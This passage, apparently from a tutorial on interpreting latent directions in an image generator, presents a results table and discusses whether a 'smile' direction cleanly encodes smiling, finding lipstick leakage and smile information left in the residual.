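| Faces that gain a smile | 82% | 3% | 2% |
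| ROIR for the mouth | 0.7 | 5.2 | – |
| Mean AD | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Maximum AD | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy of a smile classifier on the residual | 84% | 95% | 95% |
| Smiles lost after swapping residuals | 40% | 97% | – |
| FID | 12.4 | 12.3 | 12.1 |

The direction passes the first test easily. It also does well on ROIR and image quality, and its mean AD is barely higher than that of the random direction. But its maximum AD is much higher. Suppose the attribute responsible is lipstick. A change of 0.90 in one attribute adds only 0.03 to a mean over 30, and ROIR can't detect the change because the lips are inside the mouth region.

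The residual also fails, since an accuracy of 84%, where guessing would give 50%, means that it still contains much of the information about smiling. Some of that information could come from raised cheeks, which could be checked by testing only faces with similar cheekbone scores. The swap is stronger evidence. The smile direction preserves far more smiles than a random direction does, but 40% disappear when the residual comes from an unsmiling face. Unless many of those images are damaged, the residual also affects whether the later layers draw a smile.

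Someone who only wants to add smiles could use this direction after dealing with the lipstick, but it would be wrong to say that the generator stores smiling there. To find the source of the lipstick, one could learn the direction again from smiling and unsmiling faces that all lack lipstick. If the new direction adds smiles without lipstick, the old direction caused the problem. If lipstick still appears, the later layers are the more likely cause.
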